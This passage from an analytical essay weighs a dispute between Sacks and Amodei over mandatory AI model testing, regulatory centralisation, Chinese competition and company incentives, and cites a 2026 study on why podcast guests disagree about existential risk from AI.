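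Sacks's slogan treats two kinds of centralisation as one. A testing requirement gives a regulator power over release, but it leaves many companies free to own and develop models. Kahn makes a similar point about San Francisco, where more than 3,000 restaurants follow food safety rules and still compete with one another. He grants that large chains probably find the rules easier to follow. The analogy is less useful for assessing the risk of political abuse, because a government could gain far more from controlling AI than from controlling restaurants. Sacks's warning about China is more serious, because a rule that delayed only American models could bring about the outcome Amodei fears most.

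Each side has money at stake, but some people take positions that go against their own interests. A ban on Chinese open-weight models would protect Anthropic from cheap competitors, as Amodei acknowledges, so his opposition to it deserves more weight than his support for action against distillation. Google and OpenAI signed the July letter after first holding back, even though they sell closed models. Their signatures are weaker evidence, because Anthropic was by then drawing criticism for staying out and signing required little of them.

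Sacks and Amodei disagree mostly about how regulators would behave. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) found a similar pattern in *Why They Disagree*, which used language models to break down the arguments of guests on a popular technology podcast. On existential risk from AI, the guests disagreed about what would happen and what would cause it, but rarely about present facts. If governments adopted mandatory tests, some of the predictions in the August dispute could be checked by recording how long approval takes, whether new companies still reach the frontier, and whether officials block models for reasons unrelated to safety.
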